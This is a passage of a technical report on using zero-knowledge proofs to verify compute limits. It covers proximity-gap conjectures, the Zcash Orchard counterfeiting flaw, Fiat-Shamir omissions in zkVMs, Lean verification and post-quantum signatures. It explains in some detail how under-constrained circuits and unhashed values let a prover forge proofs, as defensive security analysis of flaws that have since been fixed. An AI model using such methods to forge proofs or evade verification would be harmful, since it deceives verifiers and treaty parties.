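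Mathematicians had proved that such unlucky values are rare if the verifier only needs to catch lists up to a certain distance from a polynomial, called the Johnson radius. In the example, this is half the places. The **proximity gaps conjecture** was, roughly, that they stay rare almost up to the theoretical maximum of three quarters, and many projects set their parameters as if it were true.

In November 2025, six papers on the subject appeared within a week, and three disproved versions of the conjecture. *On the Distribution of the Distances of Random Words* (Diamond and Gruen, 2025) did so with codes that become more redundant as they grow, unlike those used in practice. *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproved three widely used forms. In December, Fenzi and Sanso (2025) reported strong attacks in settings that hash-based systems use in practice,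 where the code is defined over an extension of a small field.

Mohnblatt (2025), in *Proximity Gaps*, calculated how much safer parameters would increase proof size and checking time. Parameters just outside the region known to be unsafe would add at most 2 to 3% to each, but would still rely on an unproved claim. Using only proven parameters would roughly double both, but would hardly change the operator's proving time.

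The Ethereum Foundation decided to require proven security instead of relying on conjectures, and asked zkVM teams for 100 provable bits by the end of May 2026 and 128 by the end of the year. Kadianakis (2025), in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, wrote that a system advertised as having 100 bits of security "might actually be 80", meaning an attack would take about 2⁸⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰. In August 2026 the Foundation opened a public contest in which people use AI agents to raise the proven security of one particular code, and a computer checks every entry. *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (Ethereum Foundation, 2026), which announced the contest, said that deployed systems fully reach their 128-bit target only if the conjectures hold.

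In September, Jeronimo (2026) proved a weaker form of the conjecture in *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes*, showing that over prime fields unlucky values are rare at any fixed distance short of the maximum. The Foundation had offered a prize for settling the question, and Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi (2026) had set out what remained open in *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement*. Conversations with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro were crucial to Jeronimo's result. The earlier disproofs still stand because they concern distances that approach the maximum as the code grows.

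The theorem doesn't yet help with choosing parameters. It bounds the number of unlucky values for a list of length n by nᶜ, but gives no useful figure for the exponent c. If c were 10 and the list had 2²⁰ entries, the field would need about 2³²⁸ elements for 128-bit security, far more than the fast systems use.

The proof also doesn't cover binary fields, which the fastest systems for hashing use. *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity* (Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi, 2026) gives a simpler version of the argument, but it requires the field's characteristic (how many 1s you must add together to get 0) to be larger than the amount of data, and a binary field's characteristic is 2. *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps* (Chiesa, Weissenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers have ruled out a general guarantee of this kind beyond the Johnson radius for the lists that binary-field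 systems typically use.

Even within the Johnson radius, binary-field systems lose some security to the random combination. With a list of 2²⁰ entries and a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, the best general bound on the chance of an unlucky z is about one in 2¹⁰⁸. Chiesa and colleagues reduce it to about one in 2¹²² by multiplying the second list by a random line, α + βx, instead of a single random number, and suggest this for Flock, the hash-proving system described earlier. Making the operator solve a small computational puzzle before each challenge would bring the figure below one in 2¹²⁸.

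For a quarterly report, it is sensible to use only proven parameters and accept the larger file. The settings quoted earlier for Google's system already appear to do so. They give a cheater a one in 2⁸⁶ chance of success, which is the chance that 128 openings all miss the errors in a list that is wrong in three eighths of its places. For a list four times as long as its data, an error rate of three eighths is well inside the proven region.

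### Live challenges or a hash

The remaining choice is who picks the random challenges. eth-act, a group working on zkVMs for Ethereum, notes that several leading systems start with an interactive proof and then use the Fiat-Shamir transform to turn it into a file. Two governments could instead run the interactive version, with the verifier's computer sending fresh random numbers while the operator makes the proof.

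Live challenges allow much smaller safety margins, because the operator can't retry in private as it can when a hash generates the challenges. Bitcoin's miners compute roughly 2⁷⁰ hashes a second, so they could make 2⁸⁶ attempts in less than a day. Against a live verifier, the operator gets one attempt, and a failure exposes it. A one in 2⁴⁰ chance of cheating successfully, about one in a trillion, would be ample, and Google's system could reach it by opening about 60 columns instead of the 190 needed for one in 2¹²⁸.

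The parties would also no longer have to assume that the hash function's outputs behave like random challenges, or that the programmers hashed everything they should have. Fiat-Shamir code has had serious bugs. The parties would still need a hash function for the commitments.

A live verifier could try to learn private information by choosing its challenges based on the operator's messages, which the usual proof of zero knowledge assumes it won't do. The verifier can prevent this by committing to all its challenges before the protocol starts.

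Several verifiers can choose a challenge together. Each commits to a random number, then they reveal the numbers and add them up. The sum is unpredictable if at least one verifier was honest, and unlike in a ceremony, nobody has to keep or destroy a secret afterwards. But as with Schnorr's protocol, a recording of the exchange proves nothing to a state that joins later. An operator may welcome this if it doesn't want a rival to show the operator's proofs to others. A treaty that has many members or needs an archive would be better off with the hash and the larger margin.

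### Comparing the systems

Groth16 proofs are tiny, but small size matters little in a quarterly report, so even two rivals would do better with a hash-based system whose parameters have proven soundness. Bulletproofs are poorly suited to 20,000 hidden signatures because the time to verify a proof grows in proportion to the size of the statement.

The figures in the table are for proofs of different statements. The Bulletproofs figures are for a single 64-bit range, and the Ligero figures are the earlier estimates for the example fleet. The STARK sizes are the Ethereum Foundation's targets for 2026.

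| System | Setup | Proof size | Checking time | Security depends on | Two rivals | Many parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | One per circuit | 128–192 bytes | A few ms | Pairing curves and a destroyed secret | Works if the verifier makes the parameters | Poor: each new member or circuit needs a new ceremony |
| PLONK with KZG | One for all circuits up to a set size | About 0.5–3 KB | A few ms | Pairing curves, a destroyed secret and a hash function | Works if the verifier makes the parameters | Workable: new members can add a share |
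| Bulletproofs | None | 675 bytes | 2.5 ms | One elliptic curve and a hash function | Good for the total | Good for the total |
| Ligero with sumcheck | None | About 40 MB | A few minutes | A hash function | Good | Good |
| STARKs | None, unless wrapped in Groth16 | 300–600 KiB | Under a second | A hash function, plus a conjecture if the parameters go beyond the proven region | Good with proven parameters | Good with proven parameters |

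## How could a false total pass the check?

Even if nobody kept a copy of a setup secret, a programming mistake can let an operator prove a false total. The mistake may be in the circuit, which lists the equations to be proved, or in the proof system, which proves they hold.

A circuit checks values that the operator supplies, whereas an ordinary program calculates its own results. A dishonest operator can therefore supply any values that satisfy the circuit's equations. A circuit is **under-constrained** if its equations accept values that the designer meant to exclude. The operator can then produce a valid proof of a false total, because the false total satisfies every equation. If the proof system is broken, the operator can produce a proof that passes without having values that satisfy the equations, even if the equations are correct.

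Missing equations, or constraints, are the more common problem. *What Don't We Know?* (2024), a survey of 141 vulnerabilities in SNARKs (short proofs such as those of Groth16 and PLONK), traced about 96% of those in circuits to missing constraints. QuillAudits' *Zcash Orchard Bug and Formal Verification* (2026) attributes more than 80% of the findings in published circuit audits to the same cause.

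### Missing equations

Overflow can let a false total pass the check. Suppose a circuit's numbers wrap around at 101, the limit is 20, and two chips report 60 and 55 with genuine signatures. The true total is 115, but it wraps around to 14. The difference from the limit is then 20 − 14 = 6, which passes a 5-bit range check because it lies between 0 and 31.

The circuit doesn't enforce the no-wrap condition, but a range check on each reading would fix this. If every reading had to lie between 0 and 31, the readings of 60 and 55 would fail. The largest possible total would then be 62, which gives a difference of −42. That wraps around to 59 and fails the last check.

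In zkVMs that work with 31-bit numbers, programmers have to split even a single chip's count into pieces. If they forget to check one piece or carry, a false total could pass.

A false total could pass if the circuit accepts two bit patterns for the same number. Seven bits can represent the numbers from 0 to 127, so in the field of 101 elements, the number 3 has two patterns: 0000011, which is 3, and 1101000, which is 104 and wraps around to 3. Suppose the operator's registry is hidden, and the circuit compares bits to check that each chip identity is larger than the one before. The operator could list chip 3 at the start as 3 and again at the end as 104, and leave out another chip. To prevent this, the circuit must also check that the bits represent a number below 101.

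**Exceptional cases.** To divide a by b, the operator supplies the quotient w and the circuit checks that w × b = a. If a and b are both zero, every w passes. Adding two curve points uses this kind of division to find the slope of the line through them, dividing the difference in y by the difference in x. If the operator can make the circuit add a point to itself with the ordinary formula, both differences are zero, so the operator can choose the slope and change the result. Designers sometimes omit the check for this case to save constraints, because an honest operator would never run into it.

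zkSecurity (2026) audited Zcash's circuits and found a related gap in a hash function built from curve points. For an empty message, the circuit fixed one coordinate of the result but left the other almost unconstrained, and the auditors got it to accept a wrong point. Zcash never hashes an empty message with this function, so its users were not at risk.

### The Zcash flaw

A circuit with a much more serious missing equation was in use for four years. It belonged to Orchard, a part of the cryptocurrency Zcash that hides the sender, recipient and amount of each payment. On 29 May 2026 Taylor Hornby, a security engineer working for the Zcash group Shielded Labs, discovered that the circuit would let someone create unlimited counterfeit coins. The flaw had been there since Orchard's launch in May 2022 (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026, *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*). Hornby found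 it with Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model that Anthropic had released the day before, and used the model to write a complete exploit, which produced counterfeit coins in a local test network.

To spend an Orchard coin, its owner publishes a serial number calculated from the coin and a secret key, and the network rejects any repeated serial number. The owner must also prove that the key belongs to the coin's address. The address contains two curve points, g and p, and the right key k satisfies kg = p.

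The circuit calculates kg by going through the bits of k, doubling a running total and adding points. The middle part of this loop used a copy of g that the prover supplied. The equations required the copy to stay the same from step to step, but none required it to equal g.

In the toy group, where raising to a power replaces multiplying a point, let g be 2, the right key 7 and p 13. A cheat who invents the key 5 can supply 3 as the "copy" of g, because 2⁷ = 128 and 3⁵ = 243 both leave the remainder 13 when divided by 23. The circuit then accepts 5 as the right key. In the real attack, the rest of the loop used the true g, so the attacker also had to subtract its contribution before solving for the false point.

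Each invented key gives the same coin a new serial number, so someone with one coin could spend it repeatedly. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10.

The developers repaired the flaw in two stages, which they describe in *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated*. Releasing a corrected program would have shown attackers where the flaw was, so on the night of 1 June they first had the network block all Orchard payments. On 3 June they switched the network to a corrected circuit. QuillAudits reports that the correction took two lines of code.

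Nobody can tell whether anyone used the flaw before then, because a counterfeit payment looks exactly like a genuine one. Wilcox and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone did, since many of the world's best cryptographers had missed the flaw for years.

Zcash publicly counts the coins that enter and leave each of its pools, a check called a turnstile, so total withdrawals from Orchard cannot exceed total deposits. On 28 July it opened a replacement for Orchard and restricted Orchard to withdrawals. According to The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability*, the turnstile lets outsiders audit the total supply. But Blockstream's *What the Zcash Orchard Bug Reveals About Verifiable Supply* points out that counterfeit coins left in Orchard would stay undetected.

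### The same flaw in a compute proof

A compute proof contains a very similar multiplication. To check a chip's signature, the circuit multiplies the chip's public key Q by a number. If no equation tied the circuit's copy of Q to the registry, the operator could sign low readings with keys generated on a laptop, and the proof would pass. Because the readings are hidden, the verifier couldn't tell whether this had happened, even after somebody found and fixed the flaw.

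The chips' counters could carry hidden usage into a later proof, because they only rise and each closing reading is also the next period's opening reading. Suppose the fleet ran at 70% of its peak for a quarter, and the operator forged closing readings that showed 60%. If the parties then repaired the circuit, the next quarter's proof would run from the forged counts to genuine ones, so it would include the missing 1.56×10²⁵ FLOP. To stay below the limit, the operator would have to run the fleet at about 54% of peak in that next quarter. The flaw would therefore let the operator delay counting the excess usage until the circuit was repaired. That delay might be enough for an operator that planned to break the limit once, for one large training run.

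### Challenges that the operator can predict

The verifier's challenges come from the Fiat-Shamir hash. If the programmers leave a value out of that hash, the operator can calculate the challenge first and then choose the value.

Suppose two quantities should both be zero. The verifier checks both at once by testing whether the first plus y times the second is zero, where y is a random challenge. An operator that has committed to the false values 10 and −2 passes only if y happens to be 5. But if y comes from a hash that doesn't cover the two values, the operator can find out that y is 5 and then pick 10 and −2 to pass the check.

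In March 2026, OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) described this fault in six proof systems, most of them zkVMs.

| System | What the hash left out | Date of the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jolt | Claimed results of the sums being proved | 3 October 2025 |
| Nexus | Each component's share of the lookup total | 24 October 2025 |
| Cairo-M | Public data, including the program's output | 31 October 2025 |
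| Binius64 | Public inputs and outputs | 29 December 2025 |
| Expander | Public inputs | 21 January 2026 |
| Ceno | Summary values for memory reads, writes and lookups | 5 March 2026 |

In the simplest cases, an attacker only had to solve a few linear equations. The verifier of a compute claim could limit the damage by setting the public values itself, such as the limit and the registry's root. But in Jolt, Nexus and Ceno the missing values were part of the proof, so the operator could choose them freely. To show how serious the fault is, OtterSec put vulnerable versions of Jolt and Nexus online and invited people to forge a proof of a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem.

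Each fix took only a line or two, but OtterSec gives several reasons why the mistake keeps happening. Academic papers usually describe the conversation between prover and verifier and leave programmers to work out what to hash. In a system made of several modules, each module's programmer may assume that another module hashes a value. Hashing also takes time, and developers compete on speed.

Other faults can also let a false total pass. Until it was fixed, Jolt's verifier accepted a value from the proof without checking that it matched the polynomial it was supposed to come from. zkSecurity's *Breaking Jolt’s Verifier with an Unbound Uni-Skip Claim* explains that an attacker could therefore join two halves of a proof that each looked valid but concerned different statements. In Plonky3, two different sequences of messages could produce the same challenges until the developers fixed the fault,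 according to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-46654*. Live challenges would not protect against a missing check like Jolt's.

### Proving that the circuit is correct

Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer checks step by step. Developers can use it to prove that every set of values a circuit accepts has a desired property. For the compute claim, they would need to prove that any accepted values include two validly signed readings for each registered chip, and that the total, added up in ordinary whole numbers, is at most T. In the overflow example, 60 and 55 are a counterexample to this theorem, so nobody could prove it. QuillAudits argues that an attempt to prove Orchard's circuit correct would likewise have stopped at the copy of g, since nothing linked it to the real point.

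The theorem has to be about the circuit people actually use. Before Hornby found the flaw, oxarbitrage's *Formally Verifying the Zcash Orchard Cryptographic Stack* had described a Lean proof that this kind of multiplication gives the right result. But the proof was about a model of the algorithm, and the equation was missing from the real code.

zkSecurity ran into the same difficulty after the flaw became public. During a one-week audit in June, it proved the whole Orchard payment circuit correct in Lean. Its staff had translated the circuit by hand with the help of AI, and they acknowledge that they could have accidentally proved a different circuit. The AI's translation of the hash function accepted only messages with at least one piece, which hid the gap for empty messages.

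Software can extract the equations from the code instead. Nethermind's *Formal Verification of Halo2 Circuits in Lean* (2025) describes a tool that does this for Halo2, the library that Orchard uses. According to *Grant Application*, a funding request to the Zcash community, Nethermind used the tool to find that a circuit deployed by the blockchain company Scroll could accept wrong Keccak hashes.

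Formal proofs that circuits are sound are becoming quicker to write. The Block's *ZEC jumps 12% as Zcash nears mathematical proof against hidden counterfeit bugs* (2026) reports that, according to Zcash developers, AI had cut the work from years to weeks. *Formally Verifying OpenVM's Keccak and SHA-2 Circuits* (Sun, 2026) announces Lean proofs that two sets of hash circuits omit no necessary constraint. A compute proof would need circuits from the same SHA-2 family. But zkSecurity warns that the SHA-256 circuits in the Halo2 library are known to have serious soundness flaws.

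Lean's own proof checker has also had bugs that could let a false theorem through, and its developers published two accounts of them in August. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) says that Lean now comes with four additional checkers, which can all be run with one command. Claude wrote one of these and proved it consistent, under close human supervision. Two rival states could each run the checkers on their own computers, so they wouldn't need to trust each other's auditors. They would still have to agree that the theorem matches what the treaty means, because Lean can't detect a requirement they forgot to include.

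### Using two implementations

The operator could prove the same claim twice, using circuits and proof systems built by separate teams, and the verifier could reject the claim unless both proofs passed. Both proofs would have to refer to the same published commitments to the readings. A dishonest operator would then need a usable flaw in each system. For the example fleet, a second proof might add several hours of computation per quarter.

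The two implementations have to be separate, including the libraries they use. Zcash had two programs for running its network, zcashd and zebrad, but both used the library with the missing equation, so the second program offered no protection. OtterSec's findings show that separate teams can make the same kind of mistake.

Developers can compare zkVMs before relying on them. *Introducing zkvmBlast* (Chaliasos, Ochoa and Thakore, 2026) describes a tool that runs one program on many zkVMs and on a reference simulator, then reports important disagreements. The tool looks for zkVMs that accept false results and for zkVMs that can't prove true ones.

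### Audits and deliberate fraud

AI has made audits much more effective, but a single run can easily miss a flaw. Hornby aimed the model specifically at Orchard's circuit. QuillAudits reports that the same model missed the flaw three times out of four in broader searches. The company Least Authority has people check and sort what AI finds, as it explains in *AI Assisted Security Auditing in the Zcash Ecosystem*.

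zkSecurity's AI scanner flagged the gap for empty messages and one other problem in its audit. The other concerned a function that multiplies a fixed point by a secret number. A programmer might pass the same number to two multiplications and expect both to use it, but the circuit never tied the digits it used to that number. The auditors got it to accept 5 times one point and 11 times another. Orchard doesn't depend on the two being equal. A compute circuit might, for example if it proved that two commitments contained the same count.

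In Zcash's case, Shielded Labs paid Hornby to find and report flaws. Under a compute limit, the operator would have a strong reason to search the circuit for flaws and keep quiet about any it found. The verifier would so have to search at least as hard before the first proof, and again whenever a stronger AI model came out.

Ordinary tests do little to reveal a missing equation because they use an honest prover, which never supplies the false values that the equation would have ruled out. Testers have to try to cheat. They could give the circuit the readings 60 and 55, write chip 3's identity as 104, or sign a reading with a key from a laptop, and check that it rejects each attempt. Randomly changing the values of a valid proof rarely exposes a flaw, as OtterSec notes, because an attack usually requires solving equations for the exact values that pass.

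The parties could also set up test chips whose true total is above the limit and offer outsiders a prize for any proof that the verifier's software accepts. Companies already pay for reports of software flaws. In its March article, OtterSec said it had claimed a $500,000 bounty for the Expander flaw and was waiting for the award.

### Sealed readings

The operator should also keep the signed readings, because they can be checked without the circuit. The published commitments prevent the operator from replacing the readings later. If somebody later finds a flaw in the circuit, the verifier can require the operator to prove every past period again with the original commitments and a corrected circuit, which would reject readings signed with a made-up key. At roughly seven hours per quarter on one thread, repeating ten years of proofs would take about 280 hours. Zcash can't require this of its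 users, because they are anonymous and hold the secrets to their own coins.

An inspector could also open a random sample of the commitments each quarter and check the signatures with ordinary software. Suppose the fleet ran at 70% of its peak, which would put it 8.9×10²⁴ FLOP over the limit. To hide the excess, the operator would have to forge readings showing no usage for about 815 chips with average usage. A sample of 50 chips would include at least one of those chips about 99% of the time. Spreading the excess over more chips would make it easier to find.

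A sample wouldn't expose an overflow in the same way, because every reading would be genuine. The inspector would have to notice that the 50 chips had averaged about 70% of their peak, when a fleet average above 64% would break the limit. The operator might object to this check because it gives the inspector a rough estimate of the total, which the proof is supposed to hide.

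## Will old proofs survive quantum computers?

A dispute about a compute limit could arise decades after the computation, for example if one state accuses another of having trained a forbidden model in 2027. By then somebody may own a quantum computer large enough to break elliptic curves. The counts in old Pedersen commitments would stay secret, but the computer's owner could open the commitments to false numbers, forge the chips' signatures and make convincing proofs of false totals. Old records would still be good evidence if the parties had published a hash of them before such a computer existed.

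### What the machine could undo

Peter Shor's 1994 quantum algorithm finds the number that multiplies one point on an elliptic curve to give another. For a Pedersen commitment, C = vG + rH, it finds the h for which H = hG. In the toy group, h is 8, and the commitment to 4 with the blinding value 2 is 6. An operator who knows h can claim that it committed to 1 and give the blinding value 2 + (4 − 1)/8, which is 1 when numbers wrap around at 11. The verifier checks that 2¹ × 3¹ = 6 and accepts.

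In a Pedersen commitment, every possible number has a blinding value that gives the same point. This hides the true number perfectly, but a powerful enough computer can find a false opening for any commitment. Other commitments have only one valid opening, so a powerful enough computer can find the hidden number. No scheme can guarantee both secrecy and a single valid opening against unlimited computing power. Perfect hiding suits compute records because nobody can take back a leaked secret, while the parties can use other means to keep the number from being changed.

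| Part of the scheme | Do old counts stay secret? | Could the machine's owner forge a new one? |
|---|---|---|
| Pedersen commitment | Yes | Yes, by opening it to any number |
| ECDSA signature | Yes, if the chip signed a commitment or the proof hid the signature | Yes, from the public key |
| Bulletproofs | Yes | Yes |
| Groth16, or PLONK with KZG | Yes | Yes, by calculating the setup secret |
| Salted hash | Yes, in practice | No feasible way |
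| Hash-based proof (Ligero, STARK) | Yes, in practice | No feasible way, with enough margin |

A large enough quantum computer could calculate Groth16's secret δ from the point for δ in the published parameters. It would then no longer matter how many people took part in the setup ceremony and destroyed their shares.

Quantum computers weaken hash functions less. According to *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash*, a quantum search for an input that matches an n-bit hash takes about 2ⁿᐟ² steps instead of 2ⁿ. Finding two inputs with the same hash takes about 2ⁿᐟ³ steps instead of 2ⁿᐟ², but needs a great deal of quantum memory. For SHA-384, the quantum attacks would take about 2¹⁹² and 2¹²⁸ steps, both far out of reach.

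Hash-based proofs need a larger security margin because quantum search speeds up finding a Fiat-Shamir challenge that lets a false proof pass. With settings that give a cheater a one in 2⁸⁶ chance per attempt, a quantum computer could find such a challenge in about 2⁴³ steps. These steps have to run one after another, so at a hundredth of a second each, one machine would still need about 2,800 years. Opening 190 columns instead of 128 would remove this concern.

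The operator's secrets are more exposed on its own network. A spy who records the encrypted traffic between the chips and the operator's servers today could decrypt it later with a quantum computer if the session keys came from elliptic curves. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that, according to the US National Security Agency (NSA), adversaries already collect encrypted data for this purpose. The operator can protect its traffic by using ML-KEM, the US standard for quantum-resistant key exchange, to agree on session keys.

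### Estimates and deadlines

Nobody has publicly built a machine anywhere near the necessary size, but the estimates of that size keep falling. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), from Google Quantum AI, estimates that breaking a key on the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin uses takes at most 1,200 logical (error-corrected) qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, the most resource-intensive common operation. On superconducting hardware with one error per thousand operations, this would take minutes and fewer than 500,000 physical qubits. P-384 would need roughly 1.5 times as many logical qubits and 3.4 times as many gates, if the number of gates grows with the cube of the key length. The longer key would therefore delay an attack only slightly.

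Google didn't publish the circuits but used a zero-knowledge proof to show that they work. This is a useful precedent for compute proofs, as is a bug in an earlier version that allowed false proofs. The paper's acknowledgements credit Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits with finding the bug.

The US government has set dates for phasing out elliptic-curve cryptography. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). For civilian systems, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan of the standards agency NIST. NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size, including P-384, after 2030 (Ivezic, 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*). It will forbid them after 2035, and federal agencies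 have earlier milestones of 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for signatures (EconoTimes, 2026, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*).

The purchase rule could help enforce a compute limit, because chip makers that want to sell to the Pentagon now have a reason to give their chips quantum-resistant keys. They had little commercial reason to add Jubjub signatures or BBS credentials.

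### Which old records hold up

Suppose the operator submits its proof for the first quarter of 2027, the verifier accepts it, and both publish the file's SHA-384 hash in several newspapers. In 2040, with quantum computers in use, the proof is still good evidence even if it relied on Bulletproofs or Groth16, because the file existed when nobody could have forged it and nobody can substitute another file with the same hash. A date signed by a timestamping company with RSA or ECDSA would be worthless by then, since anyone with a quantum computer could forge a signature for any date. The parties can't rule out that somebody secretly had a quantum computer that could forge the proof in 2027, but they can agree to stop accepting elliptic-curve evidence well before quantum computers are publicly expected to be able to forge it.

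If someone finds a flaw in the circuit, the operator can prove past periods again. This does not help if the records are Pedersen commitments and the operator has a quantum computer, because the operator can then open the commitments to any counts it likes.

The operator can prevent this suspicion by publishing a hash of each count and its blinding value alongside the commitment. The hash has to cover both. Suppose that in 2027 the operator committed to a count of 4 by publishing the commitment 6, but hashed only a false count, 1. In 2040 it could calculate the blinding value that opens the 6 to 1, and both the commitment and the hash would match. If the hash also had to include the blinding value, the operator would have needed that value in 2027, when it couldn't calculate it. A Merkle root over all 10,000 hashes adds 48 bytes to the published record.

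A signed reading that first surfaces in 2040 proves nothing, because the operator could have forged it with a quantum computer to show low usage, or an accuser could have forged it to show high usage. Keeping the chips' public keys secret would not help, because the manufacturer's root key is public, and the owner of a quantum computer could derive the private key from it and certify new chip keys. But if the parties published a Merkle root in 2027 that covers all the signed readings, any reading that matches the root is as trustworthy as it was then.

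An H100's P-384 identity key is fixed at manufacture, so once quantum computers could break that key, the chip could no longer produce trustworthy readings. Its old, timestamped readings would stay good. Under the rule for missing readings, the verifier would count each of these chips as running at full speed. A fleet of 10,000 would then be counted at 1.56×10²⁶ FLOP, which exceeds the limit, even if the chips had been idle.

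A firmware update could protect these chips if it came early enough. As in the proposal for Jubjub keys, each chip would sign a new, quantum-resistant key with its P-384 key, and the parties would timestamp these signed statements. The chip must generate the new key from a fresh random secret in protected memory, because the machine's owner could calculate the P-384 private key and recreate any key derived from it. If the startup code accepts firmware signed with RSA or ECDSA, an attacker could also load firmware that reads out the secret. Otto reports that the NSA's December advisory tells organisations to sort out equipment that nobody can patch, and many AI chips may be unpatchable.

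### Signatures and commitments to replace them

Besides a hash-based proof system, the chips need signatures that quantum computers can't forge. Once the operator can forge ECDSA signatures, even a sound proof that it knows a valid one is no evidence that a chip made the signature.

Hash-based signatures need the fewest assumptions. A chip first picks a random value, hashes it 15 times in a row and publishes the result. To sign the digit 6, it reveals the value after six hashes, and the verifier hashes nine more times to reach the published result. A forger could turn the 6 into a 7 by hashing once more, so the chip also signs 15 − 6 = 9 with a second chain. The forger would then have to change the 9 to an 8, which requires reversing a hash. A full signature uses one chain for each digit of the message's hash, plus a few more to sign the sum of the differences from 15.

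Each set of chains can safely sign only one message, because two signatures would reveal values that a forger could combine. Schemes such as XMSS therefore gather many one-time keys into a Merkle tree, whose root is the public key. A chip that signed every hour for ten years would need 87,600 keys, which requires a tree of 17 levels. The chip must also keep track of which keys it has used, even through a power cut. It could do this the way suggested for the usage counter, by storing a position slightly ahead of the true one.

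In the version proposed for Ethereum, a signature is about 3,000 bytes long and takes about 160 hashes to check, according to *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash*. Checking the signatures on the example fleet's 20,000 readings would take about 3.2 million hashes. If each hash took one SHA-256 compression, Flock would prove them in 76 seconds on one laptop core. So far, Bünz and colleagues describe signature checking as an extension that is possible in principle.

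ML-DSA is the standard that US national security systems will use for most signatures. It relies on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. At the strength those systems require, a signature takes 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for P-384. Checking one inside a circuit takes about 280 runs of Keccak to rebuild a large matrix from a short seed in the public key, and about 30 more to hash the other inputs. For 20,000 signatures, that is 6.2 million runs, or three and a half minutes at Flock's speed. That time excludes the arithmetic, which works modulo 8,380,417 and would need a second proof in a prime field, with about 3,800 small range and rounding checks per signature.

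The verifier can avoid this by checking the signatures itself, as in design C. If the chips signed their salted hashes with ML-DSA, the verifier would receive about 93 megabytes of signatures and check them with ordinary software. The operator would then only have to prove 20,000 hash openings and the total. Google's system would need about two minutes for the hashes, and no part of this version depends on elliptic curves.

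Design B looked best for future chips because Pedersen commitments can be added together. **Lattice commitments** can be too, but less conveniently. A toy version uses the public numbers 17, 42 and 30, with results that wrap around at 101. To commit to 3 with the small blinding values 1 and −2, the chip computes 17×3 + 42×1 − 30×2 = 33. To commit to 1 with the blinding values 2 and 2, it computes 17×1 + 42×2 + 30×2 = 161, which wraps around to 60. The sum of the two commitments, 93, is the commitment to 4 with the blinding values 3 and 0.

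The blinding values have to be small. Otherwise, anyone could open the commitment 33 to 0 with blinding values 8 and 0, since 42×8 also leaves a remainder of 33. In a real scheme, with far longer lists, nobody knows how to find a second small opening. But the blinding values grow with every addition, so a scheme that adds up commitments from 10,000 chips must allow larger blinding values and compensate with larger commitments. Each commitment would take several kilobytes instead of 33 bytes. The quantum-resistant range proofs that Christ and colleagues compared took 6 to 93 kilobytes. For records that must last, design C is therefore the simpler choice for new chips, although it lets the verifier see which chips reported.

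Some security hardware already supports the new signatures. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started Caliptra, an open design for the security block in data-centre chips. It has included circuits for ML-DSA and ML-KEM since version 2.0. The SPDM protocol, which verifiers use to request a report from an H100, has supported ML-DSA since version 1.4. Infineon's SLB 9672, a security module for PCs and servers, uses XMSS to check its own firmware updates but not to sign its reports. Amazon's key management service can sign with ML-DSA, so a manufacturer could switch its certificates to ML-DSA before it switches its chips.

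### Mathematics can fail sooner

There is some warning before quantum computers can break the old schemes, because engineers have to build them first. A new mathematical attack can appear within a week, and it can work against the replacement schemes as well as the old ones.

HAWK was a candidate in NIST's search for additional quantum-resistant signature schemes and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Its public key describes a lattice that is a rotated grid of whole-number points, and anyone who finds the rotation can sign. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found an exploitable hidden symmetry in this lattice, and Anthropic published the attack in July 2026. Straznickas and Weis (2026) prove that an attacker can find the key by repeatedly solving the standard problem of finding a lattice's shortest vector, in only n/2 + 1 dimensions, where n is 512 for HAWK-512.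 The work grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so having fewer makes the attack much faster.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) estimates that breaking HAWK-256, the smallest version, takes an expected 2³⁸ operations instead of 2⁶⁴, about 67 million times fewer. The researchers recovered working keys for two HAWK-256 challenges in a few hours on one server. The work needed to break HAWK-512 fell from 2¹⁵⁰ operations to at most 2¹⁰⁸, which is still impractical. The model took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to find the attack, guided by a researcher who did not specialize in lattices. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, according to The Hacker News (2026).

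*Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate and possibly worse attack, which runs in polynomial time if four unproved assumptions about numbers hold. In that case, even much larger keys would not make the scheme secure.

No product used HAWK, and Anthropic's attack doesn't carry over to other lattice schemes. But HAWK's appeal was its small keys and signatures, which chip designers would want. A manufacturer that had burned HAWK keys into its chips in 2025 would now be relying on a weakened scheme to sign those chips' readings.

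On 30 November Anthropic released papers on a theoretical attack that weakens the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack is not practical, but Otto reports that Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the two schemes over the long run. An MIT cryptographer said the attack would need quantum computers "larger than the Earth", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026).

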